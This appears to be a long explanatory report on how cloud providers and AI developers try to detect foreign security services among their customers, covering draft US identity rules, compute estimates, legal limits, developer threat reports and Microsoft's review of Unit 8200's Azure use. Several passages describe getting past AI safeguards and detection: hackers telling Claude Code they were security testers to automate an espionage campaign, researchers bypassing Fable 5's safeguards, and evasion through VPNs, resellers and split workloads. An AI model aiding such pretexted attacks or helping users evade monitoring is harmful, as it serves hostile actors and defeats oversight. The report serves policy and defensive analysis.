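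The resulting draft, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covered any American company that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. It set no minimum purchase and included free trials. A provider would have to collect every customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. It would also have to verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using documents or other methods of its choice, until it could form a "reasonable belief" about who they were. The department left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome. Providers would keep the records for two years after someone last used the account or closed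 it, so that investigators could still find them.

Providers would have to collect the data from American customers but not verify it. A foreign security service that registered a company in Delaware and found an American to pose as its owner might therefore have avoided verification. When the department first asked for comments several years earlier, some companies had warned that malicious users knew how to avoid identity checks.

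The ownership test was better suited to a case like Megaspeed's. The draft defined a beneficial owner as anyone with "substantial control" of a customer, whether or not that person held shares. Singapore's government says Alice Huang remained one of Megaspeed's key controllers after she stopped being a director and registered shareholder, so the company would have had to name her under this test. But a provider could not have relied on Megaspeed to do so, and would have needed another source, such as former employees or bank records, to discover an omission.

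Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large model that could help with hacking. Biden's order set the initial threshold at 10^26 operations. The report would identify the customer and disclose the training run. According to Allison and Triolo, it would also cover the expected amount of computing, the start and end dates, the model, and the customer's security practices, including past breaches. They point out that a cloud company would have to get much of this from the customer and might have no way to check it.

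The department had worried about resellers, which buy cloud services in bulk and sell them on, because a hacker who rents through a foreign reseller may leave no name with the American provider. The draft treated American resellers as providers. Foreign resellers would have to check customers' identities to the same standard, and their American suppliers would have to describe those checks to the department within ten days of a request. A supplier that received evidence that a foreign reseller was not carrying out the checks would have 30 days to end the relationship. Foreign resellers would also have to report large training runs to the supplier, which would forward the reports to the department.

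The draft did not cover foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Commenters had argued that including them would exceed the president's order, and the department agreed. A Singaporean subsidiary of an American cloud company could therefore have rented out chips in Malaysia without checking its customers' identities. An independent foreign company with its own data centre could have done the same, unless it was reselling an American service.

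Allied governments also had reasons to dislike the plan. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the reports could expose trade secrets and strengthen American dominance in AI. Allison and Triolo compare this warning with the French reaction to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that made it easier for US courts to obtain data held on servers abroad. An allied defence ministry that rented American computing would have had to identify itself like any other foreign customer, and the US government could have asked the provider for that record.

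Allison and Triolo expected a final rule before the end of 2024, but none appeared. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the training-run reports and the duties of foreign resellers. The basic identity checks came from Trump's 2021 order, so the department could still have pursued them. That autumn, Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, still described the rule as a draft.

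### What a provider can work out from the bill

Although the draft went nowhere, the calculation behind its threshold is useful to anyone who wants to know how much AI work a customer is doing. Providers charge for AI chips by the hour, and the bill supplies most of what the formula needs:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could carry out each second if it never had to wait for data. Utilisation is the share of that speed the customer actually achieves. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly that of Nvidia's H100. They run for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation:

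1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10^24 operations

The provider knows exactly how many chips the customer rented, of what type and for how many hours. It has to estimate utilisation, but this can't exceed 100%, so the customer cannot have carried out more than about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. Peak speed also depends on numerical precision, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction, but this matters little because the reporting threshold is a hundred times higher.

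For that threshold, Heim and Egan (2023) calculated in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment sent to BIS, that a customer would need at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days at the same utilisation. This would cost about $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. The customer with 1,000 chips would pay $3.6 million a month and need almost eight years. Providers hardly needed a detection system for the larger rental, because chips were so scarce at the time that anyone who wanted more than 512 usually had to negotiate with the provider, and providers often built the largest clusters for a single customer.

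The same 10^24 operations, 1% of the amount that triggered a training report, would let the customer run inference on a great deal of text. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up its weights) for each token, or word fragment, it processes. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need 2 × 10^11 operations per token, and the customer's 30 days of computing would cover 5 × 10^12 tokens, or nearly four trillion words. That is about 75 billion messages of 50 words each. The true figure would probably be lower, because chips tend to be less busy during inference, but even a tenth of it would be surveillance on a national scale.

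### Splitting the work

Customers could try to stay below any threshold by dividing a job among several providers. Banks call this *structuring*. When the US government required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, some people split their deposits to avoid the reports, and Congress later made that a crime.

Structuring is harder with a large training run than with cash. The chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections, so developers want them together in one cluster. Inference doesn't require this. A security agency with 75 billion messages could look like a modest-sized customer to each of ten providers by sending each a tenth of the messages, running a copy of the same model at each, and combining the answers at home.

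Heim and Egan suggested that providers compare their lists of large customers through *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both lists without revealing the rest. American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, though the authorities have accepted similar sharing of cyber threat information. The comparison would expose a customer that used the same name with every provider, but it would miss one that used a different shell company for each, unless the providers also compared beneficial owners and had identified them correctly.

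Heim and Egan also proposed that cloud companies tell the Commerce Department every six months how much computing they had contracted to each region, including computing below the threshold. A sudden rise in Chinese demand might show that customers were splitting up their work, or that they were renting abroad for small jobs to free their own chips for large ones. These totals would cover inference, but they would combine the use of every customer in a region, so an intelligence service's use could not be distinguished from that of banks and games companies.

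### Telling training from inference

Providers have to look at how the chips behave to tell what kind of work a customer is doing, because the amount of computing does not show it. Besides the steady power use and internal traffic that Heim and colleagues describe, Heim and Egan list several signs in an appendix that they call early research. In a large training run, thousands of chips perform the same type of calculation at the same moment, then pause to combine their results, so traffic between them comes in regular bursts. A public chatbot sends small amounts of text to many different internet addresses, and its chips are less busy at night, when fewer people use it. It can also run on many small groups of chips in different places, so the type of cluster a customer orders is also a clue.

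AWS and other providers already look for customers who mine cryptocurrency in violation of their terms of service, using the software layer that divides a machine among its users. Diagnostic tools on individual chips can give more detail by showing which small programs, called kernels, are running.

A security agency's inference could look quite different from a chatbot's, however. An agency translating an archive of recordings has no public users, so it can keep the chips equally busy day and night and send all the results to a single address. Two of the signs Heim and Egan associate with inference would then be missing. The provider could still notice that the chips were working in small groups rather than as one large cluster. It would probably conclude correctly that the workload was inference, but with less confidence than the chatbot example suggests.

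A customer's purpose is even harder to determine, because none of the four numbers in the formula depends on what the data are about. Egan and Heim proposed that customers state their purpose, but acknowledged that a provider would find the statement difficult to verify. Some cloud services also encrypt work while it is running, so even the provider's engineers can't see it.

### How far the government may make providers look

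One response would be to let providers read their customers' data and report what they find, but the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government, could prevent this. Lu argues that the government can probably demand billing figures but would have much more trouble obtaining the content of customers' data.

A private company that looks through customers' files for its own reasons does not breach the Fourth Amendment, but if it does so mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as the government's agent. Appeals courts have developed this distinction in cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images that they find, but does not require them to search. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google, which had chosen to scan its users' files, was not acting as a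 government agent. The draft rule of 2024 similarly required providers to report training runs they knew about, but not to search for them. Lu thinks a law that compelled providers to inspect training data would be more vulnerable, since they do not appear to do this for business reasons now.

Courts have also long distinguished between the content of a communication and the records a company keeps about it. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the numbers a person dialled, because the caller had passed them to the telephone company, which recorded them for legitimate business purposes. Chip-hours and payment details are similar records. Customers have a stronger claim to privacy in what they store, especially if it is encrypted. Lu cites a court that compared encrypted files to objects in an opaque container. The legal scholar Orin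 Kerr disagrees about encryption, which he likens to writing in code or in a foreign language, neither of which traditionally gave the writer constitutional protection.

Providers might reply that customers agreed to inspection when they accepted the terms of service. Courts disagree on whether that counts as consent, and none has decided the question for AI computing. Lu argues that if the government ordered providers to write software to break their own encryption, providers could also object under the First Amendment, because courts may treat code as speech and the government generally can't compel people to speak.

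All this protects American customers better than the foreign ones the draft was meant to identify. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A court might treat data on a server in Virginia differently, but a foreign army is unlikely to sue. In practice, its main protection would be the privacy that providers promise to everyone, since a provider that builds a way to read one customer's encrypted work weakens that promise for the rest.

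### Vetted data centres and the guidance of May 2025

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control rented computing through the companies that owned the chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world, with exemptions for the United States' closest allies. Cloud companies could avoid applying for each shipment by becoming "validated end users". An American or closely allied company could get one approval for data centres in most countries, while other companies had to apply for each country where they wanted to build.

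BIS had opened a first version of this scheme in 2024. Applicants had to describe their customers and security arrangements and accept visits from American officials. The Diffusion Rule also required an American company with the general approval to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States and place no more than 7% in any single country outside the group of close allies.

Vetting data centres would have given their owners a strong reason to check customers, since an owner that rented to a Chinese front company could lose its approval and therefore its supply of new chips. Vetting would also have covered some foreign-owned data centres that the 2024 draft left out. But owners would still have had to identify front companies from the same company papers and billing records as before.

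Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

The same day, BIS issued guidance on chips used to train AI models. BIS warned that a company might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train models for a customer headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS gave the same warning to owners who put chips already abroad to such a use, and to Americans who knowingly supported the training in other ways, including by providing a service.

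This guidance went well beyond the missiles and chemical and biological weapons covered in the 2009 letter, and it explicitly named a type of state security user. But it dealt only with training, so it did not cover intelligence services that rent chips to run a model already trained. It also relied on the same knowledge standard as the rules for selling chips, and a provider could still cite BIS's own advice that providers did not need to ask where a customer came from.

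## How AI developers look for foreign security services among their users, 2024 to 2026

Unlike a cloud provider that only rents out chips, an AI developer that runs its own model can read its customers' requests, so it is more likely to notice that a user works for a foreign army, intelligence service or police force. OpenAI began publishing reports on such users in February 2024, and Anthropic and Google have since published their own.

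### What a developer can check

A new chatbot user typically gives an email address or phone number, and a payment card for a paid plan. None of these shows who the user works for. Large business customers sign contracts, so the developer has a company name to look up, but a security service can register a company.

OpenAI does not allow access from China or North Korea, but people in China can use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Both groups of accounts described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) used VPNs.

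Investigators look at how and when users write. OpenAI's February 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* describes a small set of accounts that drafted emails for a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland but not in Hong Kong, and were mostly active during mainland business hours. The emails offered paid consulting work to American officials and policy analysts, much as a foreign intelligence service might approach a potential source. OpenAI did not attribute the accounts to any particular service and could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails.

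Developers also scan requests automatically. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set the classifiers for Fable 5 to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer real attacks would get through. But these classifiers look for hacking, and an intelligence officer can ask for a translation of intercepted letters without requesting anything that resembles hacking.

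OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) acknowledges that many suspicious requests fall into a "gray zone". Translating text or modifying code can be innocent or part of an attack, depending on the context. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging single requests.

Even a good automatic detector would raise mostly false alarms, because so few users work for foreign security services. Suppose an AI product has 100 million users, including 1,000 agency staff, and the detector catches 90% of the staff but also flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag 900 agency staff and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to agency staff. Someone would then have to review the accounts or find other evidence to narrow them down.

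Developers can also study usage in bulk without reading individual conversations. Anthropic described a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. An AI model summarises conversations, leaving out private details, and the system groups similar summaries. To protect users' privacy, staff see only the groups that include enough different users. Clio could expose hundreds of accounts that all ask for the same kind of political comment. A single intelligence analyst with unusual requests would probably not show up, because the group would be too small.

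A classifier can block a request as it arrives, but an investigator needs stored text to work out what someone has been doing over several weeks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's 30-day retention rule for Fable causes real difficulties with customers but allows it to investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. If a developer does not keep a customer's text, it still has the account details, the payments, and the times and volume of use. It could notice from these that an account was unusually busy, but could not find out why.

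The developer may have even less information about a customer who uses the model through another company's cloud. On Amazon's Bedrock, for example, Amazon would have to notice that a Claude customer was a foreign security service, and it lacks Anthropic's records of similar behaviour elsewhere.

Companies make up for some of these gaps by sharing *indicators*, such as email addresses and web domains that a group has used. OpenAI began investigating one likely Russian account, which produced articles about African politics, after a lead from Meta, which banned the Facebook pages that published some of the material. In another case, OpenAI linked an influence operation exposed by Anthropic to a group that OpenAI had banned the year before. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government of significant misuse patterns and to show it threat reports before publication.

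### What they have found

The first disclosures came in February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had shut down accounts used by five state-linked hacking groups. Two were Chinese, and the others were Russian, Iranian and North Korean. Microsoft had already tracked all five and tied the Russian group to military intelligence. The groups had mostly used the models for ordinary work such as translation, research and fixing code.

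In January 2025 Google reported that government-backed groups linked to more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models, and that Iranian groups used them most. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, though these included criminals and commercial propagandists as well as suspected state users. The next month, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a hacking operation that the company labelled GTG-1002.

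The main cases differ a good deal in how much evidence the companies made public.

| Case and date of report | Accounts | Grounds for the link | Stated confidence | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hacking groups, February 2024 | No figure | Microsoft already tracked the groups | Named as state-affiliated | The groups' earlier attacks, but not the accounts |
| Gemini users, January 2025 | No figure | Google already tracked the groups | Named as government-backed | The groups' earlier attacks, but not the accounts |
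| Chinese-language phishing, October 2025 | "A cluster" | Language, targets, similar malware and an email address | "Consistent with" work for Chinese intelligence | Reports by two security firms |
| Korean-language malware, October 2025 | "A cluster" | Language, time zones and overlap with a known campaign | No attribution | A security firm's report |
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | No figure | Not published in detail | High | Very little |
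| Chinese police operations, February 2026 | One | The user's own reports and matching posts online | "Associated with" Chinese law enforcement | The posts, but not the account |
| Campaign about data centres, June 2026 | "A cluster" | Chinese prompts and uploaded work reports | "Likely" a contractor for provincial governments | Posts on X |
| Campaign about US tariffs, June 2026 | "A cluster" | Chinese prompts and police vocabulary | Likely from China, institution unknown | Posts on X |

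A "cluster" could mean three accounts or three hundred, so the reports are little help in estimating how much foreign agencies use these services.

The phishing case is among those best supported by outside evidence. Security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described hackers who targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI found that someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that the hackers had reportedly also used to send phishing messages. The users also worked on code that resembled malware the two firms had described. A shared email address is less likely to be a coincidence than a shared language or time zone. It links the account to the hackers, but their connection to Chinese intelligence is still inferred from their choice of targets.

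OpenAI was more cautious about a Korean-language cluster. Its users' language, working hours and interests fitted what security researchers know of North Korean hackers, but the company said it could not independently attribute the cluster to them. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described people who were using ChatGPT to apply for remote jobs under false pretences. Their behaviour matched known North Korean schemes, but OpenAI could not determine their location or nationality.

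The account with links to Chinese law enforcement shows a security agency's work in the most detail. According to OpenAI, in mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked for help wording a status report on the same campaign, so the police had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

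The status report named a hashtag that the operation had launched. OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found that it had appeared on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October onwards, next to memes attacking Takaichi. Other documents from the user described a website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The same words appeared in the logo of a site OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence network in 2024.

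These matches are good evidence that the user had inside knowledge of real operations, but weaker evidence of how large the operations were. The user claimed that 300 operators worked on them in one province, and that the user's unit had posted more than 50,000 times on over 200 Western platforms. OpenAI could not confirm all the claims. By the user's own account, fewer than 150 of those posts had received more than 300 shares or comments.

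This account came to light partly because its owner carelessly pasted internal police reports into an American chatbot. Other users have been similarly open. One, whom OpenAI considers likely to have ties to a Chinese government entity, asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records, to give early warning when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs travelled. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built the system. It thought that individuals were using such accounts on their own initiative, rather than whole agencies adopting ChatGPT. That may be right, but an agency that used ChatGPT more carefully would also be less likely to appear in OpenAI's reports.

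Both campaigns in the June 2026 report show how hard it is to link a user to an institution. The people behind the data-centre campaign wrote posts that blamed AI for rising American electricity bills. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients, so the government's name may never have appeared on an account. Users in the tariff campaign asked for risk assessments of protests, petitions and crowd movements in Shanghai, in terms that Chinese public-security staff use. A police contractor might use the same terms, and OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

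The GTG-1002 case is the most serious and one of the hardest to check. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. According to SecureWorld (2025), a trade publication, the hackers used the programming tool Claude Code to automate 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government bodies. They told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, closing accounts and warning the targets.

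Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Some outside researchers criticised it for not publishing the technical indicators that would have let other security firms look for the same hackers in their own records. A company can have good reasons to withhold such details, since they may reveal to the hackers how it found them. But readers must then rely on Anthropic's judgement, whereas in the phishing case they could compare OpenAI's account with two others.

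Anthropic has since reported on many more groups. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and hacking groups, lists 37 numbered groups for the company's September 2026 report. The numbers alone do not show which groups worked for governments.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic had long barred users in China, but Chinese companies could still open accounts through subsidiaries in other countries. It closed this gap in September 2025. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation, wherever it operates, whose ownership puts it under the control of a country where Anthropic does not offer its products. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country.

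Anthropic justified the rule by saying that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. The rule therefore doesn't require Anthropic to show that a customer has worked for the Chinese state. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the rule as the first case of a US AI company limiting sales to China in this way.

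Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the rule cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue. He says that some of the paying customers it cut off were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. He did not name them or say what they had used Claude for, and he made the statement during a dispute in which he had reason to stress the company's patriotism.

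Indirect ownership can be hard to measure. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore company, which owns 60% of a customer in Dubai. Multiplying the two shares gives the Beijing company only 36% of the customer, although it controls the customer through the Singapore company. The control part of Anthropic's rule would cover the customer, but someone who checked only the percentage might let it through.

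A front company could avoid the ownership rule if its registered owner, like Megaspeed's, had no visible ties to China. The rule is better at excluding large Chinese companies that publish their accounts than at excluding an intelligence service that is trying to hide.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. It gave Fable 5 strong safeguards and sold it to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for defending computer systems.

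Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, effective immediately. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

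The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that much weaker models, including some of its own, could do the same. Anthropic had not received evidence that a foreign agency had used the technique.

The order itself was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce had often sent such letters to companies that supply chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the letter relied on two powers:

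- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows Commerce to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Under the EAR's military-intelligence rule, BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown raises doubts about both. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, or treated sending requests to a model over the internet as an export. BIS's opinions on cloud computing since 2009 had indicated that such use was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The firm accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern under the military-intelligence rule, but that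 rule concerns particular countries, and the order applied to every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X, according to Bove (2026), and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The order had lasted only 18 days, so the courts had less reason to decide whether it was lawful.

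Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about misuse. It announced no new check on nationality. A foreign intelligence officer with an ordinary account could presumably return to Fable 5 on the same day as everyone else, but would be somewhat less likely to succeed in using it to hack.

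### Resellers

Companies resell model access much as they resell cloud computing, often legitimately, for example by building the model into an application. The developer sees the reseller's name, payment details and internet address, but only the reseller knows who wrote the request. If access passes through a second reseller, the first may not know either.

Unauthorised resellers serve people whom the developer has barred, such as users in China. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that one such service had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The service mixed different customers' requests, so one account might contain the work of a student, a software company and a police analyst. Closing that account would inconvenience all three, but none would lose access for long.

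The developer can still read the requests if it stores them, and may notice that one supposed customer writes in many languages at all hours. That could be enough to identify a reseller. The developer could usually identify a security agency behind the reseller only if the agency's staff revealed something about themselves, as the Chinese police user did, or if the reseller was willing to hand over its records. A reseller that exists to avoid the developer's rules has little reason to keep records.

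### Downloaded models

A security agency that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own chips needs no account with the developer. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama to gather and process military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta could not cut the researchers off because it was not supplying a service. Reuters learned of the project from the researchers' academic papers.

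Chinese agencies now also have strong Chinese open models to use. In October 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek, a family of open models. It also reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek. Like the earlier tenders for Nvidia chips, the DeepSeek tenders probably leave out the most sensitive systems.

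Evidence about the police comes from the monthly reports of the ChatGPT user with links to law enforcement. One report said that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 (an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba) and YOLOv8 (a program that recognises objects in images). Others described using locally run AI to monitor and profile people, translate, and write posts. OpenAI knew of the claim only because the user had asked ChatGPT to polish the reports, and it could not confirm that the teams had used these models.

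## What Microsoft found out about Israel's Unit 8200, 2025

Israel's Ministry of Defense buys computing from Microsoft under its own name, so Microsoft has always known who the customer is. Microsoft investigated how the ministry was using its services in 2025, after journalists reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, was storing millions of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Without opening any of the ministry's files, Microsoft found evidence for part of the report and switched off some services.

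### The usage figures of February 2025

The first detailed evidence came from Microsoft's internal usage data, reported in the Associated Press investigation *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025). By March 2024 the Israeli military was using nearly 200 times as much AI from Microsoft and OpenAI as just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes).

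A multiple like 200 depends heavily on the starting point, which was probably low. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, which Amnesty International and other groups also signed, cites leaked documents that report 64-fold growth in monthly use between September 2023 and the end of March 2024. In those documents, translation and a large language model made up almost 75% of the ministry's AI use, and speech services made up the rest. That mix would suit an agency that turns recorded Arabic into Hebrew text, but an army at war also has a lot of other material to translate.

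The usage data did not show what the army used Azure for, so the AP relied on an Israeli intelligence officer, who said the army used it to transcribe and translate calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance. Analysts could then check the results against the army's own targeting systems.

OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military. That could be true even though the army used its models heavily, because the army bought access through Azure. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* describes extensive access to GPT-4 and purchases of Azure services by dozens of army units.

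### Microsoft's first review

On 15 May 2025 Microsoft announced the results of an internal review and of fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken the terms of service.

Microsoft could not see software on the ministry's own servers or its government cloud, which other providers supported, so the reviews did not cover them. *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) notes that the company did not name the outside firm or publish its report, and would not say whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military.

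Microsoft knew more about the emergency help it gave Israel to find hostages in the weeks after the Hamas attack. It approved some requests and refused others, so it must have had some idea of what each one was for. The ministry did not have to explain its purpose when it used services it was already paying for.

The reviewers had also set out to learn whether translated calls contributed to air strikes. A cloud company is badly placed to answer this because it depends on what officers did with the translations afterwards, outside Azure.

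### The report of 6 August

In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call made a more specific allegation. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. The sources said Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to keep the calls of millions of people. He met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build it a separate area within Azure.

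According to the leaked documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands in July 2025. The journalists equated this to roughly 200 million hours of audio, which works out to about 58 megabytes an hour, similar to a music file. Mobile networks compress speech about ten times as much, so the same space could hold two billion hours of calls. It could also hold drone video or office backups.

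Sources said the unit aimed to store "a million calls an hour". If the average call lasts two minutes, 200 million hours is about eight months of calls at that rate. The volume fits the project they described but does not confirm it. +972 Magazine acknowledges that it is impossible to tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because so many army units used Azure.

Accounts differ on what Microsoft's staff knew. One intelligence source said that Microsoft's Israeli executives were not supposed to learn exactly what the data were, but could easily guess once Unit 8200 told them it was running out of space for audio files. Microsoft replied that it had worked with the unit on cybersecurity and had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement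 in May that it sold cloud and AI services to Israel's defense ministry.

### A review based on business records

On 15 August Microsoft opened a second review. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which had technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft also said its standard terms prohibited the kind of use the Guardian had described.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced the first results to employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He said that the investigators had worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and that the company had not opened the ministry's content. The review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

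Microsoft has not published these records, but it is possible to see how such a review could work:

1. Investigators list the customer's subscriptions, the separate accounts under which it buys services. Internal data seen by the AP linked several of them to Unit 8200.
2. Billing and usage data show which services each subscription used, how much and in which country.
3. Emails and project documents show what the customer told Microsoft's engineers and sales staff it needed.
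4. The investigators compare all this with the allegation. A signals-intelligence unit that rents an enormous amount of storage and also buys speech and translation services looks much more like the customer in the Guardian's report than one that only rents email.

None of this establishes whether the files were phone calls, whose calls they were, or whether officers used them to plan lethal air strikes, as three Israeli intelligence sources claimed. Microsoft might have learned whether they were calls by opening a few files, but it regarded this as a breach of its promise of privacy to customers. The same promise covers hospitals and banks that use Azure, so Microsoft had both commercial and principled reasons to keep it.

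Most of the business records behind the September finding presumably existed in May, but by September the investigators had an allegation that named a unit, a country and a type of file. They could check for storage in the Netherlands far more easily than for harm in Gaza. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which he said drew partly on sources outside Microsoft whose information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments.

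Microsoft might have been able to find this by itself, since its engineers had built the separate area and its finance staff were billing for the storage. But nobody at headquarters seems to have connected these facts until journalists published them.

Microsoft also told the ministry, without waiting for proof, that it was disabling certain subscriptions. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft invited officials to show that their use had complied with the terms, but the company does not say whether they tried. A supplier that requires customers to justify their use can act without reading any content, though an agency may be unable to explain a use that is lawful but secret.

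### What changed after the cut-off

Smith did not name the unit that lost access or say which services Microsoft had disabled. According to the Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), the Israeli military still controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance work to one of them. Hossam Nasr, a former employee who campaigns against the company's Israeli contracts, called the decision an unprecedented win but said most of the contract was intact.

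Microsoft could look for such a move in its usage data, because a subscription that suddenly gained thousands of terabytes would stand out. Dividing the data among many subscriptions would make the move harder to detect. For example, 11,500 terabytes split evenly over 200 subscriptions would add less than 60 terabytes to each.

Unit 8200 may not have needed to hide anything within Azure. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025) relays a Guardian report that the unit was planning to move call data to Amazon Web Services.

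Israeli military officials told local news outlets that the unit had expected Microsoft's decision and had backed up its data beforehand (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). The cut-off came seven weeks after the Guardian's report, so the unit had time to prepare.

No public evidence shows where the data are now. If they did go to Amazon, Microsoft has lost the records that allowed it to investigate, and Amazon would have to start a new investigation from its own records.

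### Whether a supplier should have this power

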